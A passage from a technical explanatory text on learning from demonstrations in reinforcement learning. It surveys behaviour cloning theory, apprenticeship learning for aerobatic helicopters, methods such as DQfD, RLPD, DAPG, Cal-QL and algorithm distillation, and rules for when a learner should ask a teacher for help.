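The two bounds seemed to show that cloning is inherently worse on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that this is often untrue. They study cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which adds up log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded steps, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. Developers train language models to predict text with the same loss. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and the set of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's own, then with probability at least 1 − δ

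shortfall in return ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded runs. The length of the task does not appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 8.5% of R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If the agent can earn a reward at every step, R itself grows with the length of the task, so the shortfall grows linearly. Even that is as good as the guarantee for DAgger in typical cases.

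The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The clone and the demonstrator are in the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same on the clone's runs as on the demonstrator's. The recordings of the demonstrator therefore contain evidence about that chance.

The earlier example shows why this helps. A clone with an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps might make a single mistake in 10% of runs, which could cause an average loss of 10. But such a policy would disagree with about 100 of 1,000 recorded runs, so the program would reject it in favour of a better candidate. The clone might instead be wrong at every step in 0.1% of runs, which is much harder to detect but causes an average loss of at most 0.1. The old bound is still correct for a given error rate, but it combines the large loss of the first kind of clone with the second kind's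 low chance of being detected.

The result requires that the number of candidates not grow quickly with the length of the task. This usually holds when one network with one set of weights chooses the action at every step, as in nearly all practical work. If each step has its own policy, the disadvantage on long tasks returns and DAgger can help. Demonstrators who act partly at random are also harder to copy. The shortfall then shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings, and in the worst case the number of recordings needed still grows with the square of the task's length.

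In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not make clones fall further short of their demonstrators. The gap did grow with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complex policy. Each clone had the same neural network architecture as its demonstrator, so it was certain to be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. This can't be guaranteed when the demonstrator is human.

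Later work shows that cloning does worse when such conditions fail. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats text generation as imitation and finds that if no candidate matches the source exactly, training with the logarithmic loss again gives results that worsen as the text gets longer. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that when the expert's feedback contains errors, learning from fixed recordings can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a learner that queries the expert in the states it reaches itself needs only a polynomial amount. Plain cloning is therefore much better than its reputation if the data are clean and the policy class contains the expert's policy. Interaction with the expert is most useful when those conditions don't hold.

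### Learning a model from the recordings

Cloning uses the recordings only to learn what the demonstrator did. They also contain information about how the machine responds to its controls. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, use that information in the following loop:

1. A teacher performs the task several times while the program records states and actions.
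2. The program fits a model of the *dynamics*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. It finds a policy that is nearly optimal in this model.
4. It runs the policy on the real machine. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the program stops. Otherwise it adds the new data to the old and returns to step 2.

Every policy in this loop is the program's best attempt at the task. Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees, such as E³, deliberately steer towards states where the model is poor, which could easily crash a helicopter.

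Abbeel and Ng prove that their loop needs no deliberate exploration. They assume that the reward, the task length and the distribution of starting states are known, but the dynamics are not. The problem must either have finitely many states and actions, or have a next state that is a linear function of the controls and of known features of the current state, plus random noise. Given enough demonstrations and enough test runs per policy, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the loop ends with a policy whose expected total reward is within α of the teacher's. The number of rounds is polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, the task length, the largest reward and the size of the problem.

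The proof starts from the teacher's runs, which make the model accurate in the states the teacher often visits. Data added later don't reduce this accuracy, so the model's estimate of the value of the teacher's policy is always roughly correct.

Now suppose a new policy does clearly worse than the teacher on the real machine. The program chose it as the best policy in the model, so the model must have rated it at least as highly as the teacher's. The rating was therefore too high. But a model can't misjudge a policy badly if it is accurate wherever that policy goes. If its predictions are within e of the truth, except in situations that the policy meets with probability p, its estimate of the total reward is wrong by at most

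T²eM + pTM

where M is the largest reward for a single state. The failed policy must therefore have had a real chance of reaching states where the model was wrong, and running it produces data about those states. The model can be wrong about any state and action only until the program has recorded them often enough, so the number of failures is bounded.

Like any greedy learner, the agent may never try something that the model underrates, so the theorem guarantees a policy about as good as the teacher's, but not necessarily the best one. Abbeel and Ng point out, though, that even bad demonstrations are enough if they happen to visit the states that a good policy needs.

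The theorem doesn't help in deciding how many demonstrations to record. The formula in its proof gives about 74 trillion for the cleaning robot, with four moves, α = 1 and 95% confidence, although a single demonstration shows the whole route.

### A helicopter that flew better than its pilot

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, used the same loop to fly real model helicopters, each about 1.4 metres long, through flips, rolls and complete airshows. They first built a rough dynamics model from 20 minutes of flight. During violent manoeuvres, its predictions of vertical acceleration could be off by up to 3g, largely because it ignored the air the helicopter stirs up.

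An expert pilot then flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team kept about five good flights. None was perfect, but the pilot's errors differed from flight to flight. The program treated every flight as a distorted copy of one hidden trajectory, the one the pilot had intended to fly. It alternated between aligning each flight in time with the hidden trajectory, since the pilot's speed varied between flights, and re-estimating that trajectory from the aligned flights and the model of the dynamics. A simple average would not have worked, because it mixes different moments of the manoeuvre and can produce a path that no helicopter could fly. The team also gave the program some advice of the kind a novice pilot gets, such as that a flip should stay in one place.

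The matched flights also showed where the rough model was consistently wrong, so the program could correct it separately for each part of the manoeuvre. During flight, a controller replanned the next two seconds 20 times a second to keep the helicopter close to the intended trajectory.

On its first autonomous airshow, the helicopter had a typical position error of 3.29 metres. After the program added data from autonomous flights to the model, the error fell to 1.75 metres. A key assumption of the 2005 theorem is that some setting of the model's parameters is exactly right. Abbeel and colleagues say this is highly unlikely to be true for a helicopter, but that the procedure worked very well anyway.

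The pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had in his demonstrations. Its program inferred his goal from several attempts, which cancelled out many of his errors, and then pursued that goal more consistently than he could. Behavioural cloning would have copied his control movements, errors included. But even this program could not have removed an error that he made the same way every time, because it would have treated the error as part of his goal.

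The demonstrations were still essential. The team had earlier tried and repeatedly failed to write out a trajectory by hand for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. The trajectory inferred from demonstrations worked on the first flight.

### Is learning offline safe?

García and Fernández are right that the offline computation is safe, because planning inside a model can't break anything. But recording the demonstrations and running the resulting policy can still be dangerous.

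Collecting data can itself be dangerous. The first crash in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter project happened when a human pilot who was collecting data moved the sticks through their extreme positions. The strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air.

Running the policy is a risk too. Suppose the cleaning robot has one recording of the safe route, and its model assumes that every cell it has not seen is ordinary floor. The planner then finds a shorter route through E with an apparent return of 9, compared with 7.29 for the teacher's route. The robot drives into the stairwell on its first run. Abbeel and Ng's theorem doesn't rule this out. It limits the *number* of failures and counts a fall like any other poor result, so it doesn't protect a robot that can't survive one fall.

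The helicopters had a good record. Abbeel and Ng reported in 2005 that none of the dozens of policies they had flown had jerked the controls as the pilot did before the crash. By 2010, the helicopter had made 25 landings with its engine disabled, all without damage. Policies aimed at flying well seem to be gentler than those aimed at learning. However, the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch, so a person could take over at any moment. The record is therefore evidence for the whole arrangement, including that pilot, and weaker evidence for offline learning by itself.

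### States that no demonstration contains

*Coverage* is the share of the states a good policy would visit that appear in the recorded data. A cloned network outputs an action in every state, including states unlike any in the recordings, and the action alone doesn't show whether it is a guess. A learner therefore needs a way to detect unfamiliar states, like the "don't know" answer of Smart and Kaelbling's algorithm, and a sensible way to act in them.

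The sensible response to an unfamiliar state depends on the machine. A cleaning robot can stop, but a helicopter that stops controlling its rotor will crash. The helicopter has to steer back to familiar states, which requires a model of how it responds in nearby states. If a teacher is available, the learner can ask for help.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how serious poor coverage can be for robots. Foster and colleagues' argument relies on the clone choosing exactly the same action as the demonstrator. This is possible when the clone picks from a list of buttons, but its steering angle will almost always be slightly off, however many examples it has. Its success then depends on whether these small deviations die out or grow.

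Simchowitz and colleagues study systems in which disturbances die out quickly, both without control and under the expert's control. They prove that on some such tasks, a clone's error in use can still exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor proportional to 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The value of 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result holds for every policy that responds smoothly to the current state with at most a fixed amount of added noise, whatever algorithm trained it and even if the algorithm was also given the rewards.

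Imitation is difficult when the recordings fit two different machines. Each machine has an expert whose corrections keep it steady but would destabilise the other machine. The recordings contain too few deviations for the learner to tell which machine it has, so any policy that imitates well risks amplifying its own errors. In a simulation of such a task, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy.

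More complicated policies reduced the problem in simulation. *Diffusion policies*, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than a standard clone. Committing to four or eight actions at a time, known as *action chunking*, helped further. Robot developers already use both techniques, usually because demonstrators may do the same task in different ways, but these results suggest that they help even when the demonstrations show only one way. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking together with a second remedy, collecting more varied demonstrations.

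Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even plain cloning avoids explosive growth in error if the expert's control is stable and the recordings are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. Adding noise to the demonstrator's controls can produce such data, because the recordings then include recoveries. Smart's joystick driver did something similar by deliberately wiggling and taking wrong turns.

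These are worst-case theorems and simulations, and many tasks are milder. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, and its clone did no worse on longer walks. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the machine may be unstable when left alone, no method using only an expert's ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error. The helicopter team also had data from their pilot's abrupt test movements on each control and from the program's own flights. Without such data, a learner has to get the missing experience from a teacher or from trial and error.

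## How can demonstrations guide exploration that goes beyond them?

An agent that learns by trial and error can still use demonstrations. Suppose someone records one correct run through the corridor of 20 two-way choices, and the agent repeatedly applies the Q-learning update to the recorded moves. The first pass raises the estimate for the last choice, the second pass raises the one before it, and after 20 passes every correct choice has a positive estimate while every wrong one is still at zero. A greedy agent then gets through on its first attempt, whereas random exploration needed an expected 2,097,150 attempts to learn the same thing.

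Real tasks are harder because a neural network does not store a separate value of zero for each untried action. It outputs arbitrary values for these actions, which the agent has to correct through practice. Practice is also the only way for the agent to do better than the demonstrator. The main design question is what to do with the recorded demonstrations during practice.

### Keeping the recordings in the replay memory

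Deep versions of Q-learning usually store the agent's moves in a *replay memory* and train on small batches drawn from it. Each update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state, so the agent can also learn from moves someone else made. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduces an algorithm based on this, DQfD. It first trains a network for 750,000 updates on recorded demonstrations alone. The agent then starts to play and adds its own moves to the memory, but never deletes the demonstrations.

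Q-learning updates alone would fail in the first phase. The target for each recorded move includes the highest Q-value in the next state, and the recordings usually show only one action there. The values of the other actions are whatever the network happens to output, so the maximum often picks out a meaningless number, and later updates spread it to earlier states. DQfD therefore adds a *margin loss*:

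max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

where a_E is the demonstrator's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero only if the demonstrator's action leads by at least 0.8. Suppose a network gives the cleaning robot 7.29 for moving up from D and 7 for driving into the stairwell. The loss is then 7.8 − 7.29 = 0.51, and training pushes the two values apart. If the stairwell's value were 6, the loss would be zero.

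The full loss also includes TD errors over one step and over ten steps (the latter carries rewards back faster) and a penalty on large weights. The agent samples moves with large TD errors more often and gives recorded moves a bonus in sampling priority, so the share of demonstrations in the batches changes during training. In the hardest games, that share grew because the recordings became more useful as the agent reached new screens.

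A person provided demonstrations by playing each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times. During the first million steps, DQfD outscored the same kind of agent without demonstrations in 41 games, and that agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the best demonstration in 14 games, while an agent trained only to imitate the same recordings did worse than the person in all 42. Hester and colleagues also tested a simpler scheme, in which the memory starts full of demonstrations and the agent gradually overwrites them. It did worse than DQfD on both games they tried.

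Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, showed that an agent can do well without pretraining or an imitation loss. Their method, RLPD, draws half of every batch from the old data and half from the agent's own moves, so the smaller collection isn't crowded out. If the agent sampled uniformly from a million old moves and 10,000 new ones, only about 1% of each batch would be new, and it would learn little from its own mistakes. Expert moves would be just as rare if there were 2,000 of them among 200,000 of the agent's own. In the experiments, a large amount of mediocre walking data gave the agent a good start but limited its later progress, and drawing half and half removed the limit.

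RLPD also has to deal with the arbitrary values of untried actions, which sometimes grew without limit during training. It uses *layer normalisation*, which rescales the network's internal features f(s, a) so that their length is at most 1. Since the Q-value is a weighted sum of these features with weights w,

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖f(s, a)‖ ≤ ‖w‖

so an untried action can't get a value far above those in the data. Unlike the margin loss, this doesn't favor the demonstrator's actions, and the agent remains free to try others. On three tasks with a simulated robot hand, Ball and colleagues cut the old data from 500 runs to the 22 that people had recorded. RLPD still did better than earlier methods, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three.

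Robot developers have adopted this method. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) argues that drawing moves at random doesn't account for how useful each one is to the current policy, and proposes choosing them actively.

### An imitation loss that fades or switches off

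Demonstrations in an agent's memory show it where the rewards are, but the agent may still not pursue them. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. In the four-block task, the reward rose with each block in place. An agent that had the demonstrations only in its memory learned to stack one more block and then stopped, because adding another risked knocking over a block that was already earning reward.

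The remedy was to add a behaviour cloning loss. For continuous actions, the learner has two networks, an *actor* that outputs an action π(s) and a *critic* that estimates Q-values. Besides following the critic, the actor minimises

Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖², over the recorded moves (sᵢ, aᵢ) where Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))

The condition at the end, the *Q-filter*, switches off the imitation loss wherever the critic assigns a higher value to the actor's action than to the demonstrator's. Without it, the loss would keep training the actor to copy the demonstrators' mistakes, which included dropping blocks.

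When the only reward was for finishing a stack of three blocks, the full method succeeded in 99% of attempts, cloning alone in 1%, and reinforcement learning without demonstrations in none.

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, let the imitation loss fade on a schedule instead. Their method, DAPG, first clones the demonstrations and then improves the policy by reinforcement learning, with an extra term that pulls it towards the recorded actions. In round k the weight of that term is

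0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × (largest advantage in the latest batch)

where an action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same state. Apart from changes in the advantage, the weight halves about every 14 rounds.

The four tasks involved controlling a simulated hand with 24 joints, and each had 25 demonstrations. Policies cloned from these demonstrations usually failed. For example, they could often pick up a hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. DAPG's extra term helps because once the agent has learned to hold the hammer, it can still learn from the demonstrations how to hit the nail. DAPG learned each task in the equivalent of 3.3 to 6.1 hours of robot time, with a reward only for completing the task. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations needed 16 to 98 hours even with hand-designed rewards, and it never learned three of the four tasks with the completion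 reward alone. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later used DAPG to speed up learning on real robot hands.

Lowering the imitation weight on a schedule requires the designer to guess when the learner will overtake the demonstrator. *SCAPE* (2021), which uses deliberately suboptimal demonstrations, adds that the agent still copies their bad parts while the weight is falling. The Q-filter treats each state separately, but it relies on a critic that is least accurate at the start, when the agent needs the demonstrations most. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) found that a filter did worse than a gradually falling weight in every comparison, and suggests early critic errors as one reason. *SCAPE* also warns that switching the imitation loss on and off can make training oscillate. Even in Nair and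 colleagues' experiments, the filter sped up learning with three blocks but gave mixed results on taller stacks. It therefore seems safer to introduce a filter only after the critic has had time to learn.

Practice also improves a policy only in the situations it covers. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) trained a DAPG policy to move a ball that started within a 30 cm wide strip of table. The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time on that strip, but only 69% when the strip was 50 cm wide.

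### Starting partway through the task

An agent can also use a demonstration as a list of starting points. If it starts one choice from the end of the corridor, it gets through half the time, so it needs two attempts on average. The start then moves back one cell. The agent has already learned the last choice, so it has only one new choice to find, which again takes two attempts on average. Over 20 cells, this adds up to about 40 attempts. The agent doesn't need to see the demonstrator's actions.

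In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Salimans and Chen trained an agent using one human run of the game. They saved the game's state at many points in the run and started the agent near the end. Whenever the agent matched or beat the person's remaining score in at least a fifth of its attempts, they moved the start further back. The agent reached a score of 74,500, compared with about 4,740 for DQfD. Unlike DQfD, it had the advantage of restarting the game from any saved state. It also had no imitation loss to hold it to the person's style of play.

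Nair and colleagues started some episodes at random points along their demonstrations. With four blocks and a reward only for the finished stack, success rose from 1% to 54%. With six blocks and a reward that rose with each block, success rose from 4% to 32%, although each figure came from a single training run. With three blocks, success fell from 99% to 89%. They suggest that the restarts gave the agent too much practice in the late stages and inflated its Q-values, and that this does harm when the agent would have reached those stages anyway.

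Working backwards is faster but not safe. Suppose someone carries the cleaning robot to C and lets it move at random until it finds the charger, then does the same from B, A and D. On average, the robot falls down the stairs about 3.4 times before it has learned the whole route, compared with ten times before its first success if it moves at random from D. A robot that trains on a recording of the safe route before it moves need not fall at all.

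Most real machines can't start from a saved state either. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for one by having a *guide policy* play the first part of each episode. The learner takes over for the rest, and its share grows as it improves. The guide can be a policy cloned from demonstrations, a policy trained offline or a hand-written controller.

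In the corridor, a perfect guide again leads to 40 attempts in expectation. If the guide gets each choice wrong 5% of the time, it completes 19 choices in only 38% of its attempts, but the expected total rises only to 68. A guide that is too unreliable to do the whole task alone can therefore still be very useful. Uchendu and colleagues prove that simple exploration needs only polynomially many attempts with a guide, provided the guide visits the states that an optimal policy would visit. A guide that never goes near those states gives the learner no useful starting points, however competent it is at something else.

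### Covering the task without a demonstrator

If the useful part of a demonstration is its states, a simulator may be able to supply them without a demonstrator. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on tasks such as screwing a leg into a table. The user names the object to move, its goal positions and the robot's working area. A program then generates four kinds of starting state:

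- the gripper is anywhere in the working area and the object lies somewhere on the table
- the gripper is touching the object or close to it
- the gripper holds the object in the air
- the object is at its goal or nearly there, with the gripper in contact with it

Training draws equally from all four with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The agent learned the task roughly backwards without being given an order to follow, because at first only the starts near the goal led to success.

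Yin and colleagues compared training from diverse starts with three methods that each had 100 successful demonstrations. One added an imitation loss to PPO, another rewarded the agent for following a demonstration, and the third started episodes from demonstrated states chosen according to the agent's success rate. These methods made some progress when the object always started in nearly the same place. When it could start anywhere in a 40 by 30 cm area, their agents could finish the task from near the goal but struggled to complete it from the beginning. The agent with diverse starts succeeded in 95% of simulated attempts at inserting a peg, 94% at screwing in the leg and 90% at fitting a drawer.

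These policies needed the exact positions of the objects, so the team used 80,000 of their simulated runs to train a second policy that uses only camera images. On a real robot, that policy succeeded 85% of the time with the peg, 56% with the leg and 15% with the drawer. A policy trained to imitate 100 real demonstrations managed about 2% on each. That gap also reflects the much larger amount of simulated data, so the comparison in simulation is better evidence of how much the starting states help.

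Work by Yin and colleagues suggests that 100 demonstrations can handicap an agent if they narrow the range of states in which it practises. Their method still relies on outside knowledge of how a gripper can hold an object and what the goal looks like. It also needs an accurate simulator, and they leave open whether it would work with two arms or a many-fingered hand.

### Why performance drops when a pretrained policy begins to act

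Agents trained on recorded data often get worse when they begin to act, and only later improve. In one of Nair and colleagues' comparisons, the actor was first trained to imitate the recordings, but the critic started untrained. The first round of updates relied on the critic's meaningless estimates and erased what the actor had learned. Training the critic on the recordings beforehand didn't solve the problem, because they contained no data from the actor's own behaviour.

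A trained critic can cause a drop too. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on recorded actions and rewards without letting it act. Nothing would correct an overestimate during this training, so many of these algorithms lower the estimated values of actions that the recordings don't cover. The estimates may then rank the actions correctly but be far too low.

In the earlier choice between rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, offline training might produce estimates of 0.3 and 0.1, so the agent prefers the better action. Suppose it then tries the worse action once, receives 0.6, and moves its estimate halfway to that reward, from 0.1 to 0.35. The worse action now has the higher estimate, so the agent switches to it. If the agent keeps exploring, it will recover the next time it tries the better action, but until then it does worse than it did before it had any experience of its own.

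*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by putting a floor under the pessimism. While it trains offline, it adds the following penalty to the usual TD loss:

α × (average of max[Q(s, a), V_ref(s)] over the policy's actions − average of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and V_ref(s) is the average return from state s in the recordings. The first term lowers the values of the policy's own actions, but only as far as V_ref(s). In the example, if the recordings contain both actions equally often, V_ref(s) is 0.8. The estimates might then be 0.85 and 0.8, and trying the worse action lowers its estimate to 0.7, so the agent stays with the better one. Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL beat the existing methods on 9 of 11 benchmark tasks.

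There is another cause in the data that the agent trains on. When it stops using the old recordings, its memory contains only a few new moves, and the critic's values can change abruptly as it fits them. Keeping the recordings in every batch prevents this, but it makes training slow if the collection is huge. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a short warm-up instead, in a method called WSRL:

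1. The agent runs its pretrained policy for a few thousand steps without changing it, and stores the moves in an empty memory.
2. It starts ordinary reinforcement learning from the pretrained actor and critic, using only this memory and what it adds later.

The pretrained policy generates the warm-up moves, which provide the kind of data that Nair and colleagues' critic lacked. Zhou and colleagues found that with this data their agents no longer needed the old recordings, and that they learned faster than agents trained with methods that kept them. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a phase between offline training and fine-tuning, lasting 25,000 steps in one experiment, but uses it to train a new critic.

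For a physical robot, a drop in performance can mean a crash. The warm-up is as safe as the pretrained policy, since the agent only follows that policy during this phase. Neither Cal-QL nor WSRL limits what the agent tries afterwards.

### How many attempts does a demonstration save?

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical answer for one simple method. The learner first clones N demonstrations, then looks for the policy that maximises

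expected return − λ × KL(policy, clone)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets how strongly the clone holds the learner back. If the demonstrator is close enough to optimal, the number of attempts needed to find a policy within ε of the best is at most of the order of

poly(S, A, H) / (ε² × N)

up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an attempt, and poly means some polynomial in these numbers. Twice as many demonstrations therefore halve the bound on the number of attempts. A similar result holds for problems with a linear structure.

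More demonstrations reduce the number of attempts the learner needs, because they bring the clone closer to the demonstrator. With N demonstrations, the divergence between the two shrinks like 1/N, so a penalty of weight λ for departing from the clone lowers the demonstrator's score by only about λ/N. The learner can therefore set λ to about εN and keep that loss below ε. The penalised problem takes about 1/(λε) attempts to solve, so a larger λ makes the search easier, and λ = εN brings the number of attempts to about 1/(ε²N).

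The demonstrator must be nearly optimal because increasing λ with N holds the learner closer to the clone as the clone becomes more accurate. If the demonstrator is bad, the clone becomes a more accurate copy of bad behaviour. The learner would then have to weaken the penalty to outperform the demonstrator, losing much of the benefit of the demonstrations. Practical methods handle this by fading or filtering their imitation losses, but the theorem doesn't cover these methods.

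### Demonstrations from a model that has only read about the task

All of this assumes that somebody or something can already do the task. Khan, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindfolded Controller*, got their demonstrations from a *decision model*, a pretrained model that takes a description of a situation in words and returns a probability for each listed option. The description covers the task, the actions and the current state, and sometimes includes a short hint about strategy. The model isn't given the reward and isn't trained on the task.

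The method has three stages. The decision model plays some episodes, a small policy network clones its choices, and PPO improves that network using the reward. In a second version, the cloning stage also uses DAgger, so the decision model labels the states that the network reaches by itself. This takes little effort because the model, unlike a human expert, can label states at any time. All versions with PPO used the same default settings and the same number of training steps.

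| Task (mean return, higher is better) | PPO from scratch | Decision model alone | Cloning, then PPO | Cloning with DAgger, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 185.3 | 209.0 | 263.5 | 269.3 |
| Mountain Car | 0.0 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Highway driving | 21.7 | 22.7 | 21.5 | 22.9 |
| Parking | −16.9 | −19.4 | −15.6 | −26.2 |
| Four rooms | 0.000 | 0.763 | 0.679 | 0.727 |
| Six rooms | 0.000 | 0.604 | 0.471 | 0.360 |
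| Skiing | −3,899 | −3,677 | −3,348 | −3,351 |

On each of the seven tasks, the better of Khan and colleagues' two versions beat PPO alone. They describe their approach as better on all seven, but neither version was, since plain cloning was slightly behind PPO on the highway and the DAgger version was well behind in parking. The gains were clearest on tasks where PPO found no useful reward. In Mountain Car, for example, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and PPO from scratch learned to stand still to save fuel.

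The number of demonstrations ranged from one in Lunar Lander, a landing of 357 decisions, to 100 in several other tasks. The decision model landed in 18 of 20 test episodes, while the policies that started from its one landing and were then trained with PPO landed in all 20. But in the two tasks with rooms, neither trained version performed as well as the decision model. They lost part of its skill in cloning or in later training, and PPO did not restore it.

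In Lunar Lander, the plain-cloning version also fell behind PPO trained from scratch between about 21,000 and 59,000 steps. Its critic started untrained, so this may be a mild case of the drop that Nair and colleagues saw. PPO's limit on the size of each update could explain why the plain-cloning version recovered.

The outside knowledge comes partly from the model and partly from the people who write the description. When the model received PPO's raw numerical input instead of a description, it failed in all 100 test episodes with four rooms. The test environments are also small and well known, so it is unclear how good such demonstrations would be on a task that few people have written about.

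### Demonstrations of how to search

A demonstrator who knows where the charger is never has to look for it, so its recordings contain no examples of careful searching. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a teacher that has to find out what the task is. One of their five environments is a dark grid of 13 by 13 cells with a hidden goal and 50 hidden obstacles. Hitting an obstacle has a cost, and each episode has a cost budget. If B is what remains of the budget and B_max is the largest budget, the teacher tries a new move with probability

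0.1 + 0.9 × B/B_max

and otherwise usually waits. It never repeats a move that had a cost. When it has found the goal, it takes the shortest route that it knows to be free of obstacles. It has no more information than its student will have.

The student is a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. It learns to predict the teacher's next action from the recent history. A recording on the dark grid covers 50 episodes, but the student sees only 100 steps at a time, or about three episodes. On a new task, the student's weights stay fixed, so it can improve only by using its recent history. Researchers call this *algorithm distillation* because the student learns a way of learning instead of a solution to one task.

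Coverage matters here as well, and the recordings need to cover different budgets. If every recording starts with the largest budget, the student has no examples of a teacher starting with a small one. Varying the budget raised the student's average return in the last three episodes on the dark grid by 0.167, to 0.894, and lowered its cost by about 0.8 per episode, to 3.85. Returns also rose in the other four environments, but costs rose in three of them.

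Kwon and colleagues then added a correction while the student acts. A second output predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the student's probabilities change to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ × predicted cost)

λ rises after an episode that goes over budget and falls after one that stays below it. The corrected student had a lower average cost than the plain one in all five environments and a lower return in four. For a simulated four-legged robot that had to discover a speed limit, the share of episodes over budget fell from 36% to 18%. Most of that difference was already present when λ stayed at zero, so it came from variation between training runs. The average amount over budget per episode hardly changed, because the corrected student broke the limit less often but by more each time.

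Half of the recordings came from a deliberately weaker teacher, whose returns after it had found the task were about half those of the stronger teacher. A better teacher doesn't always produce better students. On the dark grid, students trained only on the stronger teacher ended with an average return of 1.087, against 0.709 for those trained only on the weaker one. But when the task was to steer a simulated robot to a hidden goal among hidden hazards, the stronger teacher's students succeeded 14% of the time, against 21% for the weaker teacher's.

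It is also unclear how much the cautious teacher contributed. Earlier students, trained on the records of an ordinary safe learning algorithm, did much worse in several of these environments, but they were tested on different tasks and trained with older settings. The student was also less careful than its teacher. On the dark grid, the teacher went over budget in about 5% of its episodes. On new layouts with the goal and obstacles closer to the edges, the plain student went over budget in 23% of episodes and the corrected one in 18%.

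## When should a learner ask a teacher for help?

If a teacher is available during training, the learner can ask what to do in states that the recorded demonstrations don't cover. A learner that asked at every step would be as safe as the teacher, but the teacher would have to choose every action. The learner therefore needs a rule for when to ask.

### Simple rules for asking

Clouse, who named this arrangement "ask for help" in 1997, had the learner ask at a fixed rate, regardless of its state. This protects a beginner poorly. Suppose the cleaning robot knows nothing and moves at random, but at each step it asks for the right move with probability 0.1. It still ends up in the stairwell on 81% of first outings. If it asks with probability 0.5, it falls on 35% of them. It asks many of its questions at A or C, where no move leads to the stairs.

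Clouse's other rule is to ask when the highest and lowest Q-values in a state are close together. It works well at the start of training, when all the values are zero and the agent asks at every step. It goes wrong in a maze, where a wrong step adds only two moves, the step itself and the step back. For example, in a maze with no traps, a reward of 10 at the exit and γ = 0.9, a fully trained agent that is 20 moves from the exit has a Q-value of 1.35 for the best action and 1.09 for a step in the wrong direction. If the agent asks whenever the gap is below 0.5, it will never stop asking in cells 14 or more moves from the exit, even though it knows the way.

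The gap measures how much the choice matters, not how much the agent knows. The rule can also fail to make the agent ask for help when it is about to do something dangerous. If a robot wrongly values the move into the stairwell at 9 and the safe move at 7.29, the gap is at least 1.71, so the robot drives into the stairwell without asking.

In Chernova and Veloso's confidence-based autonomy, the learner uses a classifier's confidence to decide when to ask for help. It trains the classifier on some initial demonstrations, then acts by itself when the classifier clearly favours one action and the current state is reasonably close to a demonstrated one. Otherwise, it requests another demonstration. It needs both tests because a classifier can be very confident in places where it has no data. For example, one that separates "steer left" from "steer right" with a straight line grows more confident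 the further a state lies from the line, even if no demonstration covers that state.

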